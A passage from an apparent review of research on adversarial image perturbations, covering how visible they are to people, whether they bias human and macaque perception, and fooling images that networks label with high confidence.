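Xu and colleagues say that their perturbations are visually indistinguishable in practice at 4 grey levels, because volunteers were correct 35% of the time, about what chance would give with three possible answers. This assumes that a volunteer who sees no difference picks an answer at random. But the honest answer for that volunteer, that both images were the same, was one of the three options and was never correct. A volunteer who gave it whenever in doubt would score 0% on invisible perturbations, not 33%.

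Dutta and Zhang's results suggest that people who see no difference tend to say so rather than guess. Their participants had four options, including "both look clean", so random answers would have been right 25% of the time, but on the best-hidden patches they were right only 4.2% of the time. If Xu and colleagues' volunteers used the "same" option as freely, a score of 35% would mean that they saw the perturbation in about a third of the pairs. Counting how often they mistook the original for the altered picture would help to settle this, since blind guesses should fall on each equally often. The published table combines these mistakes with wrong "same" answers in one rate.

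The volunteers made 780 judgements at each budget, so the 95% margin of error around 35% is a little over 3 percentage points. Even if the chance level really was 33%, the data are consistent with a true rate of 38% as well as with guessing. The real margin is probably wider, because each person's 30 judgements aren't independent.

A small study can fail to detect that people see a perturbation. For example, a person who can tell which of two pictures was altered 60% of the time might do 20 trials. A significance test at the 5% level needs at least 15 correct answers to reject guessing, and this person would reach 15 only about one time in eight. The other seven times, an experimenter could wrongly report that the perturbation was invisible.

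An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first decides how large a difference would still be too small to matter, and then assumes that the true difference is larger than that until the data show otherwise. Fazlija and colleagues did this for people's ratings of single images, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They set the margin at 0.2 points and used two one-sided tests:

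1. Test whether the data rule out that people rate real images more than 0.2 points below altered ones.
2. Test whether the data rule out that people rate real images more than 0.2 points above altered ones.
3. Call the two sets equivalent only if both tests succeed.

At the 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.2 and +0.2. Suppose two studies both measure a difference of 0.05, a large one with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15 and a small one with an interval from −0.30 to 0.40. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either, but only the large study would establish equivalence.

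Researchers still have to justify the margin they choose. Fazlija and colleagues simulated repeated draws of participants from their first three experiments and based their margin on how much the average rating of real images varied. They therefore fixed the margin in advance only for the last three of their six experiments.

Each experiment tested one "unrestricted" attack, which has no limit on how far pixel values may change. Three attacks recoloured the photographs, and three redrew them with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of them to real photographs. All participants had passed a colour-vision check and shown they could recognise obvious edits. Average ratings ranged from +0.59 to +1.03 for real photographs and from −0.52 to −1.69 for altered ones. All six attacks failed the equivalence test.

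Failing such a test doesn't prove that people can see the difference, because the result may be inconclusive, as it may be when an ordinary test fails. Here, though, the measured differences are large enough to show that people can see it. The smallest was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin, and the largest was 2.7.

Some unrestricted attacks may be less conspicuous than the ones rated here. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that these attacks may have needed larger changes than those in earlier papers because the images had to mislead an adversarially trained network. The attack that people found hardest to detect misled the network on only 8% of the photographs, compared with 92% for the most conspicuous one. People were also more suspicious of real photographs when the altered ones were harder to spot. Their average rating for real photographs was +0.59 in the experiment with the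 least conspicuous attack and about +0.9 to +1.0 in the four experiments with the lowest suspicion. Without real photographs in the test, this general suspicion would have looked like successful detection.

### Why equal norms can look unequal

A second test by Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks with the same L-infinity budget of 16 grey levels. Ten participants each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers had told them that exactly half the images were altered, although all 40 were. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from Zhao and colleagues' own attack and 30% from its predecessor. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks but aren't detection rates.

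The L2 norm doesn't explain the ranking either. People picked AnyAttack much more often than SSA-CWA, although AnyAttack's root mean square change was slightly smaller (14.5 grey levels, compared with about 15).

One thing that both norms ignore is where a change falls. A speckle that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in grass, because the grass already varies from pixel to pixel. Dutta and Zhang used this effect to hide their patches. They measure the difference between the original x and the altered picture x̂ as an average over the patch:

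D(x, x̂) = average of |x − x̂| / (√min(σₕ, σᵥ) + λ)

Here σₕ and σᵥ are the local spreads of pixel values in the horizontal and vertical directions, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the smaller spread is 0.01 in the sky and 0.25 in the grass, the square roots are 0.1 and 0.5, so the same change counts about five times as much in the sky. Using the smaller spread makes changes to straight edges count heavily too. Pixel values vary a lot across a vertical edge but hardly at all along it, so the smaller spread is low and the formula treats the edge as a smooth region, where changes are easy to see.

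Their attack first finds a place that affects the network's output and has enough texture to hide a change. It then adds D to the error that it minimises, and scales the red, green and blue values of each pixel by the same factor. An orange pixel with values of 200, 100 and 50 might become 220, 110 and 55, which is brighter but still the same orange. Although the attack doesn't limit the size of the change, participants identified its patches only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches whose changes were limited to 16 grey levels. The comparison changes position, colour and the penalty together, so it doesn't show which of them helped most. It does show that limiting pixel changes is neither necessary nor sufficient to hide a perturbation from people.

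The L-norms also give a step in the blue value the same weight as an equal step in the green one, although green contributes about 72% of the luminance of white on a standard screen and blue only about 7%. Colour-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000, an international standard, correct for this kind of inequality by converting both pixels to a colour space in which equal distances are supposed to look about equally large, and measuring the distance there. An attacker who limits this distance instead of the L-infinity norm can make larger changes where people are less sensitive to colour. But these formulas compare each pixel only with its counterpart, so they don't take into account whether the pixel is part of the sky or the grass.

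Learned perceptual distances take the surroundings into account. LPIPS, a common one, passes two pictures through a trained network and compares their activations at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. An attacker can limit this distance instead of a norm. In Dutta and Zhang's experiments, LPIPS distances were lower for the patches that participants found less visible. On ResNet-50, the average distance within the patch was 0.12 for the well-hidden patches and 0.24 for the others.

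The weakness of this approach is that the learned distance d itself comes from a neural network. A search for pictures that mislead a classifier while keeping d small may find changes that people can see but that barely affect d. A small d therefore doesn't guarantee that people can't see the changes, so a limit on d needs to be tested on people, just as a limit on a norm does.

Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that score an altered picture against its original, and found that they predicted their participants' ratings poorly. Even the best, a learned measure called TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. The Fréchet distance, which compares whole sets of pictures using a network's features, did worse. It ranked one attack's pictures as the most realistic, although people had rated them the least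 real.

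## Whether the same perturbations change what people report

Experiments since 2018 show that perturbations can change what people report seeing, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the network that a perturbation comes from. For several years before that, most researchers assumed that people who noticed a perturbation on a photograph of a cat would still call it a cat. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption thoroughly, and set out to do so.

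### A brief look at a strongly perturbed picture

People name clear photographs of cats almost perfectly, so their scores would not show a slight bias towards "dog". Elsayed and colleagues therefore made the task hard enough that people also got some unaltered pictures wrong. They showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast masks. Depending on the session, the 38 participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers left out pictures of pets on large lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so the colour alone would have revealed the answer.

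To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, they also computed each one from ten standard networks at once. They put a "retinal layer" in front of every network to blur the picture more towards its edges, because the eye sees fine detail only near the point of gaze. Without the blur, a perturbation could include fine detail at the edge of the picture that would affect a network but not a person looking at the centre. In later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues didn't find a reliably strong benefit from this layer.

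The pixel budget was 32 grey levels, which people could see on the screen. Participants saw four kinds of picture:

- an unaltered photograph, for example of a cat;
- the same photograph perturbed towards the other category, here "dog";
- the photograph with that perturbation flipped top to bottom before the researchers added it;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two categories with a budget of 40.

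The flipped perturbation is a control that has the same size, colours and textures as the original perturbation, but its details no longer line up with the photograph. On two networks that were not used to make the pictures, the unflipped perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. If people made mistakes only because the pictures were noisy, they should have made equally many mistakes with both versions.

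People made more mistakes with the unflipped version. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues report the same experiment and estimate the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Both papers use data from the same 38 participants, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Hiding one object or suggesting another

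The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the perturbation only makes the animal harder to recognize. A perturbation computed for a photograph of a cat may concentrate on the cat's ears and muzzle, and flipping it may move those changes to the background. People might then make more mistakes with the unflipped version just because it covers the parts that identify the cat. If the only choices are "cat" and "dog", someone who can't make out the animal will choose "dog" half the time, even if nothing in the picture looks like a dog.

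Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this. In a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, 50 online participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the effect in the timed experiment. The result also counts against the claim in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that perturbations from standard networks fool people only when time is short.

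The aeroplane pictures avoid this problem because they contain no cat or dog to hide, so damage to the aeroplane would favour neither button. In all three groups, participants still chose the perturbation's target category more than half the time, most often with spiders and snakes and least often with vegetables. They also answered faster where this bias was stronger, which Elsayed and colleagues interpreted as a sign of confidence. Some of the perturbation's effect on people is therefore in the same direction as its effect on networks. However, the perturbation was large and participants saw the pictures only briefly, whereas most attacks on networks use much smaller perturbations.

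### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. With no time limit, people chose between two versions of a photograph, for example picking which version of an omelette looked more like a cat.

A pair can reveal an influence that ordinary naming hides, because whatever the photograph itself contributes is the same on both sides. Suppose the omelette gives an amount p of evidence for "cat", and the two perturbations add a and b. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, then

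P(choosing the version with a) = Φ(((p + a) − (p + b)) / √2) = Φ((a − b) / √2)

and p drops out. With a − b = 0.07, people choose the more cat-like version 52% of the time. In a naming task, p stays in. If an omelette's evidence for "cat" normally falls 3 standard deviations short of what someone needs to call it a cat, they will do so on 0.13% of trials, and an extra 0.07 raises that to 0.17%. An experimenter who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the influence (at the usual 5% significance level) would need about 5,000 paired choices, but about 200,000 naming trials with each kind of picture.

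The researchers ran three experiments of this kind, each with four target categories or pairs of categories. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for the average bias over all four budgets, in percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

| The two versions | Participants | Bias | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 | One version may simply look sharper |
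| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | The unmirrored perturbation may look more distorted |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

The comparison of "cat" with "truck" is the most convincing. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others, and their choices changed with the question. If they had preferred the sharper or the more distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one each time. The mirrored control is stricter than the top-to-bottom flip in the timed experiment because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom. In a separate test, people found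 the unmirrored versions more distorted, but this didn't explain their choices.

The bias grew with the perturbation limit and was already reliable at 2 grey levels, though tiny. The gap given earlier for that limit, 52% for people against 85.3% for the network, comes from the "cat" and "truck" design. Inattention can't explain much of that gap. If people were as sensitive as the network whenever they looked properly, they would need to have ignored the pictures on about 94% of trials. The researchers also removed participants who failed checks such as choosing the more cat-like of a cat and a dog.

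When people named single pictures, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. Nobody took the omelette for a cat in any ordinary sense, whereas networks changed their answers. Networks are therefore still more sensitive to the perturbations than people are, but these experiments rule out the idea that the perturbations are meaningless noise to people.

The network's design made some difference. Another 396 participants compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can combine information from distant parts of it. At a budget of 16, people more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of the target. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. In a less direct comparison, people's choices matched the perturbation on 51.5%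 of trials for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, which was not a reliable difference.

### Perturbations from an adversarially trained network

Gaziv and colleagues produced far larger changes by computing perturbations from a different kind of network. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three with adversarial training against attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

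A simplified example suggests why adversarial training could matter to people. Suppose dogs and cats differ in two features, a faint texture and the shape of the muzzle. Turning a dog's texture into a cat's takes a change with an L2 size of 1, while changing the muzzle takes 20. A standard network can use both features, so the smallest change that flips its answer is to the texture, which people may never notice. During adversarial training with a budget of 3, the attack can reverse the texture in every picture but not the muzzle, so the texture no longer helps predict the label. The trained network has to rely on the muzzle, and changing its answer then requires altering the muzzle, which people also look at.

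The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from the standard network hardly changed people's answers. When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph at an L2 budget of 30. The effect was much the same when people saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds as for 800.

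The 90% figure shows that people could no longer reliably see the original animal, but not whether they saw another animal or nothing recognisable. Someone who recognised nothing and guessed among the nine buttons would also miss the original category 89% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested targeted perturbations, pushing each photograph towards each of the eight other animals in turn. At the same budget, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the original with a photograph of the target animal, again within the budget, and using targeted perturbations from the standard network both had almost no effect.

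The effect didn't depend much on the starting picture. People chose the target 51% of the time when the perturbation started from animal pictures from a different source, 55% with miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with random noise. The noise result is especially useful because noise contains no animal to cover up, although the researchers say some targets often looked unconvincing when made from noise.

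The effect on people also depended on the strength of the adversarial training. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Perturbations from the network trained at 10 had broadly similar effects to those from the network trained at 3, but had to be somewhat larger to cause the same disruption. Weak training may leave the network using some features that people ignore, and very strong training may remove some that people use. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that people's resistance to perturbations comes from anything like adversarial training.

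People were also less sensitive than the networks. The fair comparison is again with a network that was not used to make the pictures, in this case a surrogate with the same design and training but different initial random weights. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the adversarially trained surrogate did to be disrupted at the same rate. The surrogate with standard training changed its answers at perturbation sizes that barely affected people's answers.

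### When a perturbation draws a new object

An L2 budget of 30, or about 20 grey levels per pixel value, may be too large to count as small. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, cite earlier work which found that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to change people's answers just by pasting in an object of another category. Lee and DiCarlo, who both worked on that paper, later wrote the 2023 study with Gaziv. The blending comparison doesn't fully answer this objection, because blending spreads a faint photograph over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates the entire change in one small area.

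If the perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a frog, people who answer "frog" aren't making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people gave the original photograph, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change what the picture showed. That assumption is harder to defend for Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, since 800 milliseconds of viewing didn't help people recognize the original animal. Whether people were fooled or the picture changed doesn't matter for the human-model gap, because people's answers and the network's moved together in either case, so the perturbation isn't a case of excess sensitivity.

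Whether a perturbation changes what people report matters for robust accuracy, which counts only the original label as correct. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* shows a small CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse that people no longer called a horse after an attack with a budget of 8 grey levels. A network that agreed with them would be marked wrong. The paper estimates that the 10% of attacked pictures that people got wrong are of this kind. If people's 90% accuracy is the highest achievable, the network's 74% is about 82% of that maximum.

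The paper also fitted formulas for how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, and these level off near 90% too. The agreement is suggestive, but the human study was small, and the formulas reach that level only with far more computation than the roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations used to train the best network.

The 10% probably depends on the network attacked as well as on the budget. It comes from attacks on a highly robust network, and Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a standard network would change fewer of people's labels. As networks improve, the pictures they still get wrong may increasingly be ones that people also misname, which would make the benchmark less informative about the top-ranked networks. The paper proposes that attacks should produce only pictures that still fit their original labels. Someone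 would have to determine which pictures those are, and automatic measures have been poor substitutes for human judgement.

### Neurons that respond when people don't

A perturbation could also affect the brain without changing anyone's answer. Guo and colleagues looked for such effects in macaques, in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Their electrodes recorded from 21 sites, and since neurons offer no gradients, the researchers built a network to stand in for them:

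1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and connect its later activations to 21 outputs, one for each site.
2. Use PGD on this network to find, for each site and photograph, the change within an L2 budget that should alter the site's firing most.
3. Show the monkey the original and the perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes that follow.
4. Train the network on the new recordings, and repeat the next day with fresh photographs.

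The process ran for six days. Between the second day and the last, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7 times. The researchers measured a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = average over photographs of [largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the spread of its responses to ordinary photographs. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

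IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The first result fits the usual view that primate vision is more robust. The difference in the second may be larger than measured, because the attacks on the networks were white-box, while those on the monkey relied on an imperfect substitute model.

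Perturbations with an average L2 size of 4 made sites respond to pictures from their least preferred category as strongly as to pictures from their most preferred. At a size of 10, sites fired 310 spikes a second on average to the perturbed pictures, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. A size of 1 still had a measurable effect, though turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change (√3, or about 1.73). People could hardly detect a change of size 1. When they saw two pictures in quick succession and had to say whether they were identical, they were right 51% of the time, with chance at 50%.

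Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that perception seems robust while the neurons behind it are sensitive. They suggest that perception may not be robust, or that some later stage of processing corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that the paradox arises only if a few neurons are enough to signal an object's category. If the category depends on a large population, a perturbation can greatly change one neuron's response with little effect on the population as a whole. For example, if a decision used the average response of 1,000 neurons, a perturbation that shifted only one of them by 5 standard deviations would shift the average by 0.005 standard deviations.

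Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the perturbations didn't change what the monkey saw, which Guo and colleagues hadn't tested. The assumption seems reasonable at an L2 size of 1, because people could barely tell the pictures apart. It is less safe at larger sizes, because an attack on a single neuron isn't designed to change the category an animal sees, whereas Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations were.

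In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single sites to small groups. They recorded from about ten IT sites in a macaque on one day, fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings overnight, and used it to design perturbations for the next day. These could be designed, for example, to raise the activity of one site or a chosen combination while leaving the others unchanged. Across the four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, conducted in three monkeys, the typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the standard deviation of normal responses and about two and a half times the size of the unintended shift. The network had predicted even better control.

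Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues steered neurons with pictures that looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of the IT cortex may go with the same visual experience. That would support Lonnqvist and colleagues' view. But the study didn't test what the monkeys or any people could see in the pictures, so it leaves open whether the changes also affect perception. The method also limited only the side effects in other neurons, not the pixel changes.

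Adversarial training has been useful in models of the human brain too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used human brain scans to study regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. It reported that perturbations revealed brain-like patterns of response in models built on adversarially trained networks, but not in models built on standard ones. Most of the analysis used perturbations that people in a pilot test couldn't detect.

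### Which perturbations separate networks from people

The size of a perturbation is a poor predictor of whether it will affect people. The 32-grey-level perturbation in the timed experiment has an L2 size of 48.7 by Guo and colleagues' conversion. It raised people's error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control, while a smaller perturbation from an adversarially trained network changed most of people's answers.

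| Source of the perturbation | Budget | Effect on people | Effect on networks not used to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several standard networks | 2 grey levels | Chose the intended version 52% of the time (chance 50%) | Chose it 85.3% of the time |
| Ten standard networks with a retinal layer | 32 grey levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped control | Succeeded 57% to 89% of the time |
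| One standard network | L2 of 30 | Hardly any change in naming | Strong disruption of a standard surrogate |
| One adversarially trained network | L2 of 30 | About 90% of answers changed; 60% matched a chosen target | Similar disruption of an adversarially trained surrogate at about half the size |

The tasks differ too much to compare all the rows exactly. The two rows with an L2 budget of 30 can be compared directly, because Gaziv and colleagues used the same photographs, task and budget for both and varied only the network used to make the perturbation. Perturbations made with standard networks change networks' answers much more than people's, though they can bias people slightly in the same direction. Once the budget is large enough, perturbations made with adversarially trained networks change the answers of both, and people are still less sensitive but by a smaller margin.

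Adversarially trained networks may still not sort pictures as people do. In the targeted test, people failed to choose the intended animal about 40% of the time. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* argues that a perturbation can transfer when a network and people share only some of their sensitivities. It found that adversarially trained networks agreed with people no more often than chance on pictures designed to make those networks disagree with one another. The networks had trained against L-infinity attacks, which may have affected the result, since Gaziv and colleagues found that L-infinity training produced much weaker targeted effects on people than L2 training.

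## Unrecognisable images that a network names with confidence

The perturbations described so far start from a photograph, and most leave it recognisable. Fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence, can be made without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) and made such images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Some look like television static and others like abstract wallpaper, and AlexNet labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence.

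### Breeding an image

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used evolutionary search, which needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradient. Their version, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for each category:

1. Start with random images and record the network's probabilities for each.
2. Pick one of the stored images and change it slightly at random.
3. Pass the changed image through the network.
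4. Wherever the new image gets a higher probability than a category's current champion, make it the new champion.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for thousands of generations.

A change to the best "lizard" so far can therefore produce the best "baseball".

How the images look depends on the encoding, the form in which the search stores them. A direct encoding stores every pixel's colour separately. At first, each mutation gives every stored number a 10% chance of changing, independently of its neighbours, so the images look like static. An indirect encoding stores a formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one mutation can alter the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues used a compositional pattern-producing network, which builds the formula from sines, bell curves and other simple functions. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves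 mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom.

Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet recognised, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped to produce recognisable pictures too. But on MNIST digits, both encodings produced unrecognisable images with a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 categories.

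Many of the indirectly encoded images contain part of their target, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange against blue for "starfish". The search did not need to produce the whole object, because a few features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories were enough for a confident label. Some images repeat such a feature many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks tend to learn the parts of objects rather than their overall structure.

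The softmax step helps explain the high confidence. It compares the categories' raw scores only with one another, so adding the same amount to all 1,000 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one score is 11.5 higher than the others, and the others are all equal, its category gets a probability of 99%, however weak the evidence that the image shows any object.

Nguyen and colleagues give a more general explanation. A classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given an image, and so divides the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no training images. An image deep inside the "baseball" region can get a high probability for that label even if it is far from every photograph of a baseball. A model that also learned p(x), how likely an image is to occur, could lower its confidence for such an image. They couldn't test this because no such model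 worked well enough on ImageNet-sized images at the time.

### Fooling newer networks

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by retraining networks with an extra category for fooling images. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the new category, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the encoding.

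Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the original searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the self-attention network ViT-B/16. The direct encoding's poor result on AlexNet was largely due to a short search. The median confidence was 26% with about 8,000 trial images per category and 99.9% with 50,000. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool this way, with a median of 95% after about 8,000 trial images per category.

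Gupta and colleagues also tried a simpler method. Starting from a black image, they changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time and kept each change only if it raised the target's probability. After 50,000 attempts per image, the median confidence was between 97% and 99.6% on the three networks, with less than 4% of the image changed. Retraining on fooling images slowed this method, but the median confidence was still at least 97% after up to 150,000 attempts.

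The same trick works on networks that have no fixed list of categories. OpenCLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and scores how well a picture matches a caption by how similar their lists are. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) altered a white image to match a target caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". In 94% of cases, the finished image matched its target better than any of the other 999 captions, though only 0.29% of its values (about 440 numbers) had changed. The results usually look like blank canvases with a few coloured dots, but their average similarity to the target caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. These similarity scores don't have to add up to 1, so softmax can't be the whole explanation for fooling images.

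### Ninety per cent of people or ten per cent of answers

A fooling image must also be unrecognisable to people, and for several years researchers mostly assumed that these images were. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this assumption in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In their first four experiments, online participants saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' indirectly encoded images. Most participants had to guess which label a machine had given each image, but one group answered the question "What is this?" instead. A fifth experiment used eight of the static-like images. Participants saw a label with five example photographs and picked the static-like image that matched it best.

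Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. With all 48 labels to choose from, the figure was 88% among participants who guessed the machine's answer and 90% among those who named the image themselves. The researchers preferred this measure because a person's raw score also depends on attention, motivation and time spent on each image.

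Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* by calculating mean agreement, the percentage of images on which the average participant chose the network's label.

| Task | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
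| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.08% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.08% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

In the 48-way tasks, the typical participant agreed with the network on about five of the 48 images. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on even half of them.

The two measures differ so much because matching the network on two images was enough to count as above chance. Someone who guesses blindly expects to match on one image in 48. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability that a blind guesser gets k matches is

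P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. On Zhou and Firestone's measure, a group of blindfolded people would score

26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

The results of 88% and 90% are still well above 45%, so most participants weren't just guessing. But the measure is a poor guide to how often they agreed with the network. If everyone had a 3 in 48 chance of matching the network on each image, mean agreement would be only 6.25%, but the first measure would already be 88%.

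Inattention doesn't justify the larger figure. If people always agreed with the network when they paid attention and guessed otherwise, a mean of 10% would imply that they paid attention on only about 8% of trials.

Agreement also varied widely between images. One of them, a chain-link fence, arguably shouldn't count as a fooling image, because nearly everyone would recognise it. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement on 79% of the images when participants guessed the machine's label, whereas Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48. The first count includes any agreement above chance, while the second presumably includes images where agreement was above chance but not statistically reliably so. The network's label was among people's five most popular choices on 63% of the images, but on three-quarters of them some other label was more popular.

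### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses. One fooling image shows a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". People would pick "volcano" over a random alternative such as "penguin" even if they didn't see a volcano in the image. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this objection, so they ran the experiment with the network's second choice as the alternative. Participants shown a golden blob, for example, had to choose between "bagel" and "pretzel". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network usually gave its first choice more than 99% confidence, so its second choice wouldn't necessarily tempt people.

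One experiment used harder alternatives. For ten of the images, the researchers chose three wrong labels that shared some obvious feature with the picture. The choices for the orange curve were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". A hundred people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. Another hundred, who saw the same images with random wrong labels, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available, including the similar ones.

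A second experiment kept the random labels and changed the images. Evolution had produced five images for each category. One group of participants picked the one most like the category and the one least like it, and new groups then tried to label them. Agreement was well above 25% for the best images and below 25% for the worst. The low score for the worst images isn't surprising, since people had already picked them as bad examples. But the network was about equally confident about both sets, so its confidence didn't predict whether people would see a resemblance.

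Agreement also depends on how the images are made. It was at chance for directly encoded MNIST images and for static-like ImageNet images made by Dujmović and colleagues. They made the ImageNet images by starting from random noise and taking gradient steps until the network was more than 99% confident. Participants chose from three of these images, and agreement was not reliably above chance for any of them. Agreement had been higher for Zhou and Firestone's eight evolved static images, perhaps because several have a faint object-like patch near the middle.

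All of this compares people with the network that the images were made for, using that network's outputs but not people's responses. Other networks also disagree with the original one. In Nguyen and colleagues' transfer tests, AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, to 21% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. Comparing people's 10% only with the original network's 99% therefore overstates how much people differ from networks in general.

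To make the comparison fairer, Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence, and tested people on 20 of them. When the alternatives were random wrong labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. When the alternatives were competing labels, they agreed less than 25% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that networks share something people lack, though the selection favoured disagreement because the researchers had removed images that plainly showed their category and based the competing labels on what other people said the images looked like.

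Zhou and Firestone showed that "totally unrecognisable" was too strong a description of many published fooling images. People can match them to the network's labels more often than chance would predict, even when they aren't asked to imagine a machine's answer. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that a network has no way to express. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the images resemble bagels and pinwheels in the same way, and don't claim that people recognise the objects.

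Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement between people and networks is weak, comes mostly from a minority of images, and can disappear when a different set of wrong labels is used. These results are consistent with the earlier finding of above-chance agreement, but they contradict Zhou and Firestone's description of it as "surprisingly universal".

### A large change that keeps the label

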